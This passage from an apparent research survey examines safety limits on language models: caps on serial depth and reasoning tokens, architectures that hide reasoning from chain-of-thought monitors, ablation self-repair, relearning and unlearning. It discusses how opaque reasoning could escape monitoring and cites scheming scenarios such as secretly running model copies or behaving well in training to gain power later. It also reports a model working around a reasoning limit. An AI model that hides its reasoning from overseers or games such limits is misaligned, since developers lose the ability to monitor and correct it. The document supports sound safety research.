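The derivation assumes that errors grow by the same factor in every layer. It then divides the network's capacity, which is proportional to d · log n (where d is the network's width and n is the length of the text), by log d and gets log n. This omits a factor of d / log d, which would raise the bound several hundredfold for a model with a width of 4,096.

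The thesis also contains an inconsistent figure and loose bounds. For GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers and a width of 768, the formula gives 17.6, but the thesis reports 19.5. The theorem on fine-tuning allows an accuracy of roughly 68% at a depth of 40, while fine-tuning in Guo's experiment recovered 3.2 percentage points, so the experiment hardly tests the theorem. Guo's separate bound on planning allows 89 steps in a block-stacking puzzle where the models managed fewer than two.

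The remaining evidence is a measurement on models with at most 13 billion parameters. Their accuracy on addition, logical proofs and grid navigation fell at broadly similar depths, and the models with more layers generally stayed accurate to somewhat greater depths.

### What networks learn to do in one pass

The rotation task gives cleaner evidence. He and colleagues gave small transformers a list of rotations from the set of 60 and asked which single rotation they add up to. The order matters, so it isn't enough to count how often each rotation occurs, and a guess is right one time in 60. To make learning as easy as possible, training supplied the correct intermediate result at every position. Without a chain of thought, the networks could follow the list this far in one pass:

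| Layers | Rotations followed |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

Longer lists did not extend these limits, so depth is a real bound. But doubling the layers nearly quadrupled the number of rotations the network could combine, presumably because it combines neighbouring rotations in parallel, like adding a list of numbers in pairs. One layer can therefore replace many sequential steps, and a cap on layers allows more silent reasoning than it may seem to.

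Networks that wrote down the running result after every rotation were always right, even on the longest lists tested, which had 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced this text with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, which is about chance. The replacement tokens still gave the network more to process in parallel, but they carried no intermediate results from one pass to the next.

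Other results in the study show limits of training rather than depth. Networks that wrote down only some of the running results stayed at chance, though they should have been able to compute the missing steps, since a four-layer network could follow about 30 rotations in one pass when training supervised every position. For another set of 60 operations, a shallow solution exists for lists of any length, but training found only part of it, and accuracy on long lists was about 25%. Better training might find the rest without adding layers.

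He and colleagues also gave a worded version of the rotation task to Qwen3, a family of open Chinese models, using models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With a chain of thought, the largest model was right 62% of the time for four rotations and 29% for eight. Without one, no model scored above 3% at any length. A lack of depth can't be the main reason for these low scores, though He and colleagues present the results as agreeing with their theory. A two-layer network trained for the task could follow eight rotations, and the Qwen models did just as badly on a version where the order doesn't matter and counting is enough. The Qwen models had probably never learned to do this kind of task in one pass.

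Ordinary mathematics gives a better idea of how much current models can do without writing out their reasoning. He et al. erased the chains of thought of four open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and made them answer at once. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, but the models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, with the largest model solving the most. On the harder problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, the largest model's accuracy fell by 82 percentage points.

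Larger models solved more problems in one pass, but the share that depended on written reasoning stayed about the same. Larger models are usually deeper, so some of the one-pass improvement may come from extra layers rather than from width or knowledge. On the other hand, these models had been trained to reason in writing, and training them to answer at once might have raised their one-pass scores. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also suggests that models rely on the text. It reports that in mathematics and logic, the final answer emerges only towards the end of the written reasoning, a sign that the models plan little ahead internally.

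### Slow growth in depth, faster growth in everything else

Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters per token. Under a common rule for training efficiently, active parameters grow with the square root of training compute, so depth grows with the eighth root of compute. If compute grew fivefold each year, depth would rise by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000.

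Because network depth is growing slowly, a cap on it would hinder developers little for now. They have obtained more serial computation by letting models write more, and they have little need for much deeper networks. But a cap set a little above today's depth would leave plenty of room for silent reasoning to improve, because developers could make models wider, give them more knowledge and train them better.

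A direct test of silent reasoning would reveal such progress. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated the length of math problems, measured by how long people would take to solve them, at which models that must answer immediately succeed half the time. Greenblatt uses this length as a rough indicator of the opaque reasoning that could help a model scheme against its developers. Models could handle longer problems when the prompt repeated the question or contained filler tokens, though neither adds layers. The extra tokens compensate by adding width, which according to He and colleagues' analysis can help only with the parts of a problem that a network can work on in parallel.

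Gould, Ward and colleagues estimated similar time horizons for frontier models in *Think Fast* (2026). Sheffield and colleagues welcome such tests but point out that a poor result is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may not be trying hard to find the answer without writing out its reasoning. Training the model for the test could solve this problem but could also teach it new abilities. A test also comes too late to inform the choice of architecture, whereas a developer can calculate serial depth in advance.

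A depth cap offers more protection against harmful behaviour that takes more serial reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues expect many of the worst cases to take a lot, such as secretly running copies of a model inside a company or behaving well in training to gain power later. This is plausible if the model has to develop and revise its plan from scratch, but less convincing if training has already stored the plan in the weights. The chess networks could play moves that Stockfish had found by searching, without doing any search themselves. A language model might similarly need only to recognise a situation in which a familiar strategy applies.

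### How designers can put the depth back

The most direct way around the limit is to add another route from the network's top layers back to its bottom ones. Several designs do this, with very different effects. The figures below assume the example model, which has 60 layers and a depth of 5,160 per forward pass.

| Design | What the model carries forward unread | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
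| Ordinary chain of thought, any length | Nothing | 5,160 |
| Looped transformer, four rounds per token | Activations from one round to the next | 20,640 |
| Latent reasoning, 1,000 steps | Activations in place of tokens | 5.16 million |
| Memory made of activations, read and rewritten 100 times | Stored activations | At least 516,000 |
| Cache shared between lower and higher layers | Results from higher layers | Grows with every token |

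A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Looping need not make the model deeper, since 60 layers used twice have about the same depth as 120 separate layers, with half as many layers to store. But a developer can then increase the number of rounds, and some versions let it vary from one token to the next. Sheffield and colleagues note that a twofold increase in depth from looping would equal years of growth in ordinary transformers.

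Latent reasoning removes the readable step. In Coconut, a design from Meta, the model feeds its final activations back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. Each step adds the depth of a whole forward pass. Other designs feed back a blend of several tokens, or reason in new symbols unrelated to human language. He and colleagues point out that a fixed number of latent steps still can't solve tasks whose serial work grows with the input. But designers don't have to keep the number fixed, and each latent step can carry much more information than a token.

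A model can also use latent reasoning while writing ordinary text. The "full-bandwidth transformer", proposed in 2026, passes activations along with the tokens. Its chain of thought might look normal even if the activations carried most of the reasoning, so a developer could not detect this by reading the text.

An opaque memory has the same effect over a longer period. The depth stays the same over any number of sessions if the model saves its notes in plain text. But if it saves activations, then later reads, processes and saves them again, serial computation can build up across sessions without a readable step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that neither the model's size nor the length of its text then limits the depth.

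Transformers cache intermediate results for earlier tokens so that they don't have to compute them again. Normally each layer has its own section of the cache, so information from earlier tokens only moves up the stack. A research paper on looped transformers also proposed sharing the cache between layers at different depths. A low layer could then read what a higher layer had computed for an earlier token and pass the result up the stack, and this could repeat at every token. The longest unreadable path would therefore grow in proportion to the length of the text, even though the model still produced one readable token at a time.

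Recurrent designs don't always add this much serial depth. Mamba and DeltaNet, two alternatives to standard attention, normally update a hidden state token by token, but an equivalent parallel calculation has only moderately greater depth. Kimi-K3, an open model, uses a kind of DeltaNet. Sheffield and colleagues therefore find its higher depth somewhat concerning, but probably less concerning than the same depth from stacked layers.

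Connecting many models can increase unreadable computation without adding much serial depth. Agents that exchange readable text add nothing to this depth, however many there are. If they exchanged activations instead, a large group could work on a problem together with nothing readable passing between them. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation of any group of models linked through activations, since measuring depth alone would miss most of the increase.

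Finally, a company could train a deep model with long latent reasoning, then train an ordinary transformer on its outputs. The second model would have low depth and pass the check, but it might have skills it could not have learned by itself. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies disclose when they do this.

In all these cases, the designers or the training process make up for the limit, so the model doesn't have to. Anyone with access to the architecture and the training plan could spot most of these changes before training begins, though outsiders usually have neither. The hidden look-ahead in chess and Sokoban networks was harder to find, and took a research project for each network.

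### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is to judge depth from outside. OpenAI reported in its September 2026 system card that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models, according to Sheffield and colleagues. Some news reports suggested that Astra might be a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to concerns about the architecture by saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

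If Pachocki counts depth in roughly the same way as Sheffield and colleagues, this rules out long latent reasoning, which would multiply the depth by hundreds or thousands, but not a modest loop. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been about as deep or slightly shallower. Sheffield and colleagues therefore think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They think this could be one reason its reasoning is harder to monitor, though they stress that the cause is unclear. At the rate they project for ordinary transformers, a threefold increase in depth would take more than five years.

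## Limiting how long a language model may reason

A cap on serial depth doesn't limit how much reasoning a model can write out. Developers can limit that separately, without changing the network, by restricting how many tokens the model may write before it answers. They mostly do this to save time and money. As a safety measure, a token limit would reduce how much planning a model can do for each decision. But it would also work against the aim of the depth cap, because a tight limit on readable reasoning rewards models that do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

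### Setting the limit

The simplest method is a hard cut-off. When the model reaches the limit, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, combine this with the reverse, adding the word "Wait" when the model tries to stop too early, and call the pair budget forcing. Developers can also state the limit in the prompt and rely on the model to keep to it. Muennighoff and colleagues compared several versions on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, using a model with 32 billion parameters:

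| Method | Runs that kept to the limit | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 56.7% |
| Token limit in the prompt | 40% | 40.0% |
| Limit on reasoning steps in the prompt | 60% | 36.7% |
| Instruction to think briefly or at length | 50% | 36.7% |

Budget forcing can cut a model's reasoning short or extend it, and it reached its best score by extending it. Without budget forcing, the model scored 50.0%. Each result comes from at most five runs, but the reasons for the failures are clear enough. The model could not count its tokens reliably. When the prompt limited the number of steps, the model wrote longer steps when allowed few and shorter steps when allowed many, so the total length hardly changed. Muennighoff and colleagues say that the model "learns to hack its way around the compute constraint". On a very small scale, it made up for the limit on steps by changing the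 number of tokens per step, which was not limited.

A more reliable method is to build the limit into training. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, each with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens. The reward was

reward = c − 0.0003·|target length − actual length|

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer that runs 1,000 tokens over therefore earns 0.7, which is still better than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. A second version treats the target as a maximum. In that version, a correct answer at the limit earns 0.5, a shorter one earns more, and a longer one earns less. The average length came within about 3% of the target in maths but was 20% to 40% off in other subjects. Training of this kind produces a habit, so a developer who needs a guarantee would have to add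 a hard cut-off as well.

Commercial developers have adopted the method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a large Korean model with both of these rewards, using limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### What a limit costs

A hard cut-off can stop the model before it has an answer. He and colleagues kept only the beginning of each chain of thought and found that accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) gives a simple formula for the loss:

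accuracy = F·a + (1 − F)·b

Here F is the share of chains that finish within the limit, a is the accuracy of those chains, and b is the accuracy of the chains the limit cuts off. If a is 90% and b is 10%, a limit that cuts off half the chains lowers accuracy from 90% to 50%.

Training a model to keep to a length limit recovers much of the performance lost to a hard cut-off. At limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than a similar model with a hard cut-off. The version of L1 with a maximum length also matched a model trained without length targets, though that model's last round of training had limited it to about 4,000 tokens too. L1 did less checking at tight limits. Words that signal self-correction and verification were about twice as frequent in its 4,096-token outputs as in its 512-token ones.

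On problems that need a lot of calculation, a tight limit can still reduce accuracy even when the model has been trained with it. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a model trained with a 512-token budget scored 52.9% on a test of decisions that need such calculation, compared with 61.7% for a model trained without a length penalty. The effect of a limit also depended on how many tokens a question had taken before the limit was imposed. For a model with 4 billion parameters, a 2,048-token budget raised accuracy by 2.5 points on questions that had taken fewer than 512 tokens and lowered it by 5.9 points on those that had taken more than 2,048.

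On easier questions, the limit may not restrict the model at all. *ReasonLab* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions. Switching reasoning on added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4, but raising the reasoning budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added at most 2.1 points for any of the four model families. At the medium setting, the models used 7% to 20% of the tokens they were allowed. If a regulator halved those budgets and scores didn't drop, the result wouldn't show whether the models can compensate for a limit, because they would still have had more tokens than they used.

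### Many short attempts

A model that can't write one long chain of reasoning can write many short ones at the same time. Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, using an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They filled its reasoning section with a sentence saying it had finished thinking, so it went straight to writing a solution. On AMC 2023, an American school mathematics competition, this method scored 51.3% with a limit of 700 tokens, while ordinary reasoning cut off at the same limit scored 28.9%. At around 3,500 tokens, ordinary reasoning did better on a single attempt, but with two or more attempts per problem, the short method was more likely to produce at least one correct answer.

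The model still reasoned in these attempts, by working through the problem in its solution. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) reports that models recover suppressed reasoning steps this way, with longer answers on harder questions. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, reports that models also often reason when the prompt tells them not to. On one programming test, Ma and colleagues' method hardly reduced the number of tokens. A model can therefore easily get around a limit that covers only the official reasoning section, even without trying to.

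For formal proofs, Ma and colleagues used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, to pick out the correct attempts. Short attempts run in parallel matched full-length reasoning, even though the longest of them was only a seventh as long and together they used only a quarter as many tokens. A single short attempt was already about as accurate as a long one on these tests, so much of the full-length reasoning was unnecessary.

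Without a checker, the results were less impressive:

| Test and limit per attempt | At least one attempt correct | Majority vote | Vote weighted by confidence | Most confident attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 3,500 tokens | 77.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| AIME 2025, 3,500 tokens | 53.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 tokens | 95.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% | 57.5% |

On the 2024 AIME, the model produced a correct answer among its attempts for about 77% of the problems, but the best voting method selected the correct answer for only 50%. Voting over short attempts can still replace a long chain. On a set of Olympiad problems, the weighted vote scored 55.8%, compared with 54.1% for a single full-length chain, and the longest short attempt was a ninth as long as that chain.

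### Why rare successes need a good checker

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 10 attempts, this is 89% if p = 20% and about 1% if p = 0.1%.

The correct attempt is only useful if somebody can identify it. Choosing one of the ten at random succeeds no more often than making a single attempt. Voting helps if the wrong answers are scattered, but if 20% of attempts give the correct answer and 40% make the same mistake, the vote will usually pick the mistake, and more attempts make this more likely.

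A checker avoids this problem, but it has to be more reliable when successes are rarer. The last column of this table assumes a checker that accepts every correct answer and also 1% of the wrong ones:

| Success rate of one attempt | Ten attempts contain a success | Attempts needed for an 89% chance | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 10 | 96% |
| 1% | 10% | about 220 | 50% |
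| 0.1% | 1% | about 2,230 | 9% |

If only 0.1% of attempts succeed and a checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in a hundred, most of the answers it approves will be bad. Parallel attempts can therefore best make up for a token limit on tasks with exact checks, such as writing formal proofs or programs with thorough tests. An agent that has to persuade someone or keep a plan secret often can't test its attempts before committing to one.

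Real attempts aren't independent either. An average success rate of 20% could mean that the model solves every problem one time in five, or that it always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest. Ten attempts would raise the score to 89% in the first case and leave it at 20% in the second. Ma and colleagues found that the variety of answers differed less from question to question when the model skipped its reasoning, and they suggest this may partly explain why the model gained more from repeated attempts in that mode.

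*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (October 2026) reports similarly mixed results. On MBPP+, a benchmark of short programs, eight attempts without reasoning came within 0.2 percentage points of one attempt with reasoning and took less than half the time and energy. But neither approach was consistently better across benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a harder programming benchmark, the attempts without reasoning included a correct program that the available tests failed to select for 12.5% of problems. With reasoning, this fell to 3.4%, so longer reasoning also made correct programs easier to identify.

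Short chains also appear to be more accurate. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the shortest of several chains for the same question was more accurate than a random one, by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points on maths tests. Muennighoff and colleagues found the same pattern and suspect that short chains were often on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and attempts to fix them. Forcing every chain to be short would not put it on the right track. When Muennighoff and colleagues instead resampled until the reasoning happened to stay under 3,500 tokens, it took an average of 655 tries.

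### A graph that short attempts can't get through

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) constructed a task in which parallel attempts are a very poor substitute for longer reasoning. The task uses a graph, which is a set of points, some of which are connected. The model receives a list of the connections in random order, a starting point and two possible destinations, and must work out which destination it can reach from the start.

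In the main version, the model must pass through a series of junctions to reach the destination. From each junction, a short route and a long route lead to the next one, and a third route is a dead end. All the points have random labels, so the model can't tell the routes apart without following them. With a long chain of thought, the model can try a route, find that it fails, and go back. If the chain of thought has room only for the shortest way through, the model has to guess correctly at every junction.

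At the first junction, the chance of picking the short route is 1 in 3. Later junctions have a fourth option, the unused route back to the previous junction, so the chance there is 1 in 4. For a graph of depth d (the number of choices along the way), a short attempt succeeds with probability

1 / (3·4^(d−1))

At a depth of 5, a single attempt has a 1 in 768 chance of success. Ten attempts have about a 1.3% chance of including a success, and reaching a 90% chance would take about 1,770 attempts. At a depth of 10, a single attempt has a 1 in 786,432 chance. By contrast, the length of a chain that can backtrack grows only in proportion to the depth.

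The experiments agreed closely with this calculation. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small transformers on different kinds of written search and tested them at a depth of 5. Models trained to write only the shortest route never found a valid one. Models trained to write a direct route, short or long, found one in 11% of cases, and models trained to record their whole search, including dead ends, always found one. The short attempts failed even though anyone can check a route perfectly by following it through the list of connections.

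Mirtaheri and colleagues also proved several limits for a simplified reasoner that can look up the neighbours of only one point at a time. On a graph made of two separate paths of 100 points each, this reasoner can always find the right destination with 99 look-ups, but it does no better than chance with 49 or fewer. For the graphs with junctions, the number of attempts a majority vote needs grows exponentially with the depth, even if each attempt is somewhat longer than the shortest route. Nobody has proved that transformers are restricted in the same way as this reasoner. A separate theorem avoids the simplification, but it covers only chains of constant length and assumes an unproved conjecture about circuits.

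Three open language models with 32 billion parameters behaved similarly on a smaller graph. They needed about 1,000 tokens to do better than guessing, partly because they used many of them to describe their approach. Additional attempts helped only beyond that point. A model therefore needs some minimum length of reasoning. Above that minimum, parallel attempts can replace longer reasoning, but it may take exponentially many of them.

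It is unclear how common such tasks are. Mirtaheri and colleagues limit their conclusion to the setting they studied, and they can't rule out that better training would produce a model that does more with a short chain. A longer chain also helps only if the model uses it well. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that nobody has shown that ordinary models do better by repeatedly revising their answers than by making independent attempts. The models tend to get stuck on the same answers.

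A model can also split a single attempt at a problem into branches that run at the same time. *Parason* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to do this. With at most 2,048 tokens on the longest path through the branches, the model scored 34.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 16.8% for a version without the extra training. A limit on the longest path would encourage this kind of division, while a limit on total tokens would count every branch. On the graph task, a model could explore all the routes from one junction at once, but it would still have to take the junctions in order.

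### Better models under the same limit

A developer can also keep the limit and improve the model. At about 800 tokens per problem, L1 averaged 47.8% on four maths tests, compared with 45.6% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. L1 also beat Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, by about 7 points at a similar length. So training a model to reason can make up for its small size as well as for a short chain of reasoning, at least in the subject the training covered.

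The best evidence on how quickly models improve under a fixed limit comes from tests in which they are not allowed to write any reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, summarises the results of *Think Fast*, which tested 14 models from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026) on 43 benchmarks. The researchers measured each question's difficulty by giving it to o3-mini, an older reasoning model, eight times and taking the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. Without any reasoning tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500. People take roughly three minutes to answer questions of this difficulty.

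The token figure has doubled about every 437 days. If the trend continues, it will reach about 3,700 tokens by 2028 and 12,000 by 2030. A complete ban on written reasoning would therefore restrict models less every year, even if everyone obeyed it, which is a problem for a regulator who wants to keep models below a fixed level of danger. Models under the ban would also fall further behind unrestricted models, because the length of software tasks that models can complete with written reasoning has been doubling about every 182 days. A company that complied would therefore be at a growing disadvantage to competitors that didn't.

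The slower trend may already be out of date. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate that would mean a significant acceleration. The estimate is uncertain because the tests contain too few long tasks. Astra may also have a greater serial depth than earlier models, in which case a new architecture would partly explain why it can do more without writing out its reasoning.

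### Packing more reasoning into fewer tokens

Training can also teach a model to do written steps silently. An early version, in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained one network to predict the internal activations of another that had learned to reason in writing. Deng and colleagues (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method:

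1. Train the model to write out all its steps. For 12 × 34, it writes 48 + 360 and then 408.
2. Remove some of the reasoning tokens from the training examples, and train the model further until it has adapted.
3. Repeat until no reasoning tokens are left and the model goes straight from the question to 408.

The written steps guide the model during training, and the finished model no longer needs to write them. This is a form of amortised planning, like that of the chess networks that learned from a search program. The substitution is unwelcome for safety reasons, because it replaces reasoning that people can read with reasoning hidden inside the model.

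Later methods kept several intermediate steps but replaced the text with activations. Coconut, Meta's latent-reasoning design, was trained by scoring only the final answer, while CODI's training compared the model's hidden reasoning as a whole with a written version. *SIM-CoT* (2025) added guidance for each hidden step, which made training more stable. A limit on reasoning would have to count every pass through the network, because counting only text tokens would miss these hidden steps.

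Reasoning can be compressed only so far when each step depends on the one before, because a fixed number of passes through the network can't complete serial work that grows with the input. He et al. also prove that, on such tasks, no fixed number of passes can closely imitate the chain of reasoning that a successful model produces, so generating all its tokens at once would not work either. Multiplying two-digit numbers is far from this limit. Nobody knows where the limit is for ordinary mathematics, let alone for planning against a developer, so a regulator can't use the theorem to decide how many tokens to allow.

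## Removing a component or a body of knowledge from a trained model

Limits on depth, horizon and reasoning length restrict how a model computes. A developer can also remove something the model already contains, such as a layer, a group of neurons or its knowledge of a subject. The model can compensate for the loss without having a goal or making a choice. The rest of the network may offset the loss the next time it runs, or later training may rebuild what the developer removed.

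### Switching off a layer

Researchers often study a network by ablation: they switch off one part and measure how much worse the network does. They set the part's output to zero, or replace it with the output the part gave for an unrelated text. Later layers sometimes offset the loss within the same forward pass, an effect known as self-repair, so a part can matter even if performance hardly changes without it.

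*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters by switching off one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. Each layer adds directly to the answer's logit, the score a model gives a possible next token before turning scores into probabilities. Switching off a layer that adds 1 should lower the logit by 1 if nothing else changes. But when the researchers switched off attention layers (which carry information between tokens) in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the expected drop. For example, when they switched off the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 added more than usual.

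Some developers randomly switch off parts of a network during training, which could teach it to compensate for missing parts. This model compensated even though its developers had not trained it that way.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, switched off single attention heads while models of several families processed ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but switching it off lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. On average the repair was incomplete, but it varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

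Early layers seem harder to replace. In experiments by McGrath and colleagues, switching them off did a lot of damage, even though they add almost nothing directly to the answer. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports that TabPFN 2.5, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, typically did not recover from losing an early layer.

### Brakes that were already on

Some of the repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before it chooses a token, a model rescales its activations to a standard size. Switching off a head usually makes the activations smaller overall, so the rescaling enlarges everything that is left. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head adds 0.5, and the rescaling grows by 2%. The logit then changes by

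0.02·15 − 1.02·0.5 = −0.21

and the rescaling has made up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this effect offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they warn that the figure is rough.

They also found neurons that normally counteract an earlier head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

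Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that brakes like this neuron explain self-repair in general. They studied four language models that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers turned this signal down in stages, then reversed it, and measured how later parts of the network responded. Most followed a straight line:

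contribution = own + γ·λ

Here λ is the strength of the signal (1 in normal operation, 0 when it is gone, −1 when it points to the opposite verdict), and "own" and γ are fixed numbers for each part. With an own value of 0.5 and a γ of −2, a part lowers the score by 1.5 in normal operation and raises it by 0.5 when the signal is gone. If a part were a backup that switched on only after damage, a plot of its effect against λ would bend instead of forming a straight line. Of the 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those counteracted it.

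Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to rescaling. This may not contradict the earlier estimate of 30%, because reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shrink the activations the way removing a component does. Their main evidence also comes from a single task with a one-word answer.

Components that counteract other components seem to be common in undamaged models, too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of the seven model families studied, layers partly reverse the output of the layer before them. The larger a layer's output was, the more the next layer reversed. Removing a layer whose output is partly reversed also removes much of what the next layer would have corrected, so the net loss is smaller than the removed layer's output suggests.

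### Less repair in larger models

A component that was only slightly suppressing an answer can't restore much of it by stopping. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested how this changes with model size. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data, and prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". They switched off attention heads that look up the right name, choosing the amount of damage so that every model lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution.

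| | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Offset by the rest of the network | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Loss that remained | −0.05 | 0.38 |
| Braking before the damage, as a share of the normal score | 25% | 5% |

The small model recovered completely, but about three quarters of the loss remained in the large one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models first favour the right name too strongly and then reduce that preference, while larger models need less of this correction and so can recover less by weakening it.

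The large model's backup heads still helped. In a test with somewhat more damage, preventing the most responsive ones from adjusting raised the remaining loss from 0.58 to 0.88. But the total response of all the remaining heads was small, possibly because some changed in the opposite direction.

If this pattern holds more widely, a developer who tests a removal on a small model will underestimate its effect on a large one. That would help if the removal is a safety measure, because less of the removed ability would come back by itself. However, looking up a name in a sentence is a very simple skill, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards.

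### Retraining after pruning

Further training can restore far more than self-repair. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, worked with small language models that they had trained to label names of people, places and organisations. They ranked each model's neurons by how strongly they responded to place names, deleted the top half, and trained the model again on the same task. For DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the results on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

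| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 |
| After pruning | 0.034 |
| After two more passes through the training data | 0.915 |
| After eight passes | 0.928 |

After retraining, other neurons had taken over responding to place names. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to them, but after retraining an earlier layer did. The neurons that took over had often already responded to related words. One that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well. A developer who checked only the deleted neurons would have missed this, because the ability can return while those neurons stay deleted.

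However, this recovery shows only that the remaining neurons could learn the task. It does not show that they had kept a hidden version of it. The model had originally learned the task in three passes through the data, so two passes of retraining amounted to most of the original training. The retraining data also contained labelled place names.

The method of choosing neurons is also doubtful. In another model, DistilGPT2, deleting the neurons most responsive to place names lowered the score from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. If the chosen neurons had been essential to the task, deleting them should have lowered the score more than deleting neurons at random.

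### Two models with the same answers

To tell hidden knowledge from new learning, researchers need to compare the altered model with one that never had the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made this comparison with languages:

1. They trained one model on English and Korean text, and another on English only.
2. They trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions, including its poor ones for Korean, until the two behaved almost identically.
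3. They trained a fresh network, with random weights, to copy the same predictions.
4. They then trained all three on Korean and measured how quickly each learned it.

The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the others, while the fresh copy learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division in place of Korean, gave the same result. The difference lay in the weights, so no test of the models' answers before the last step could have revealed it.

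This is a problem for unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget one subject while keeping the rest. Most unlearning methods reward the right outputs, but the model's knowledge of Korean remained even when its outputs were perfect.

After unlearning, Lee and colleagues therefore trained a fresh network to copy the altered model, which is called distillation. The copy learned the abilities that the altered model still displayed but did not learn most of the hidden ones. Copying a teacher helped the chess networks get around a ban on search, but here it makes a limit more secure because the teacher no longer displays the unwanted ability.

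A variant that takes less computing power than training a fresh network blends the altered model's weights with random noise, then uses distillation to repair the damage. Adding more noise made relearning slower, but repairing the damage took more computing power. At its strongest setting, this method was as resistant to relearning as training from scratch on filtered data and needed 60% to 80% of the computing power. Most of these experiments used small models and simple tasks. The copies also relearned faster when the original unlearning had been poor.

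### Knowledge that was never learned

Developers can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by removing a subject from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology that could be relevant to weapons, using a harmless stand-in for the truly dangerous material. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for specialist terms. More than 90% of the documents contained too few to raise concern and went straight into the training data.
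2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and removed those about the unwanted subject.

A stricter filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. When tests on the unwanted subject did not show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

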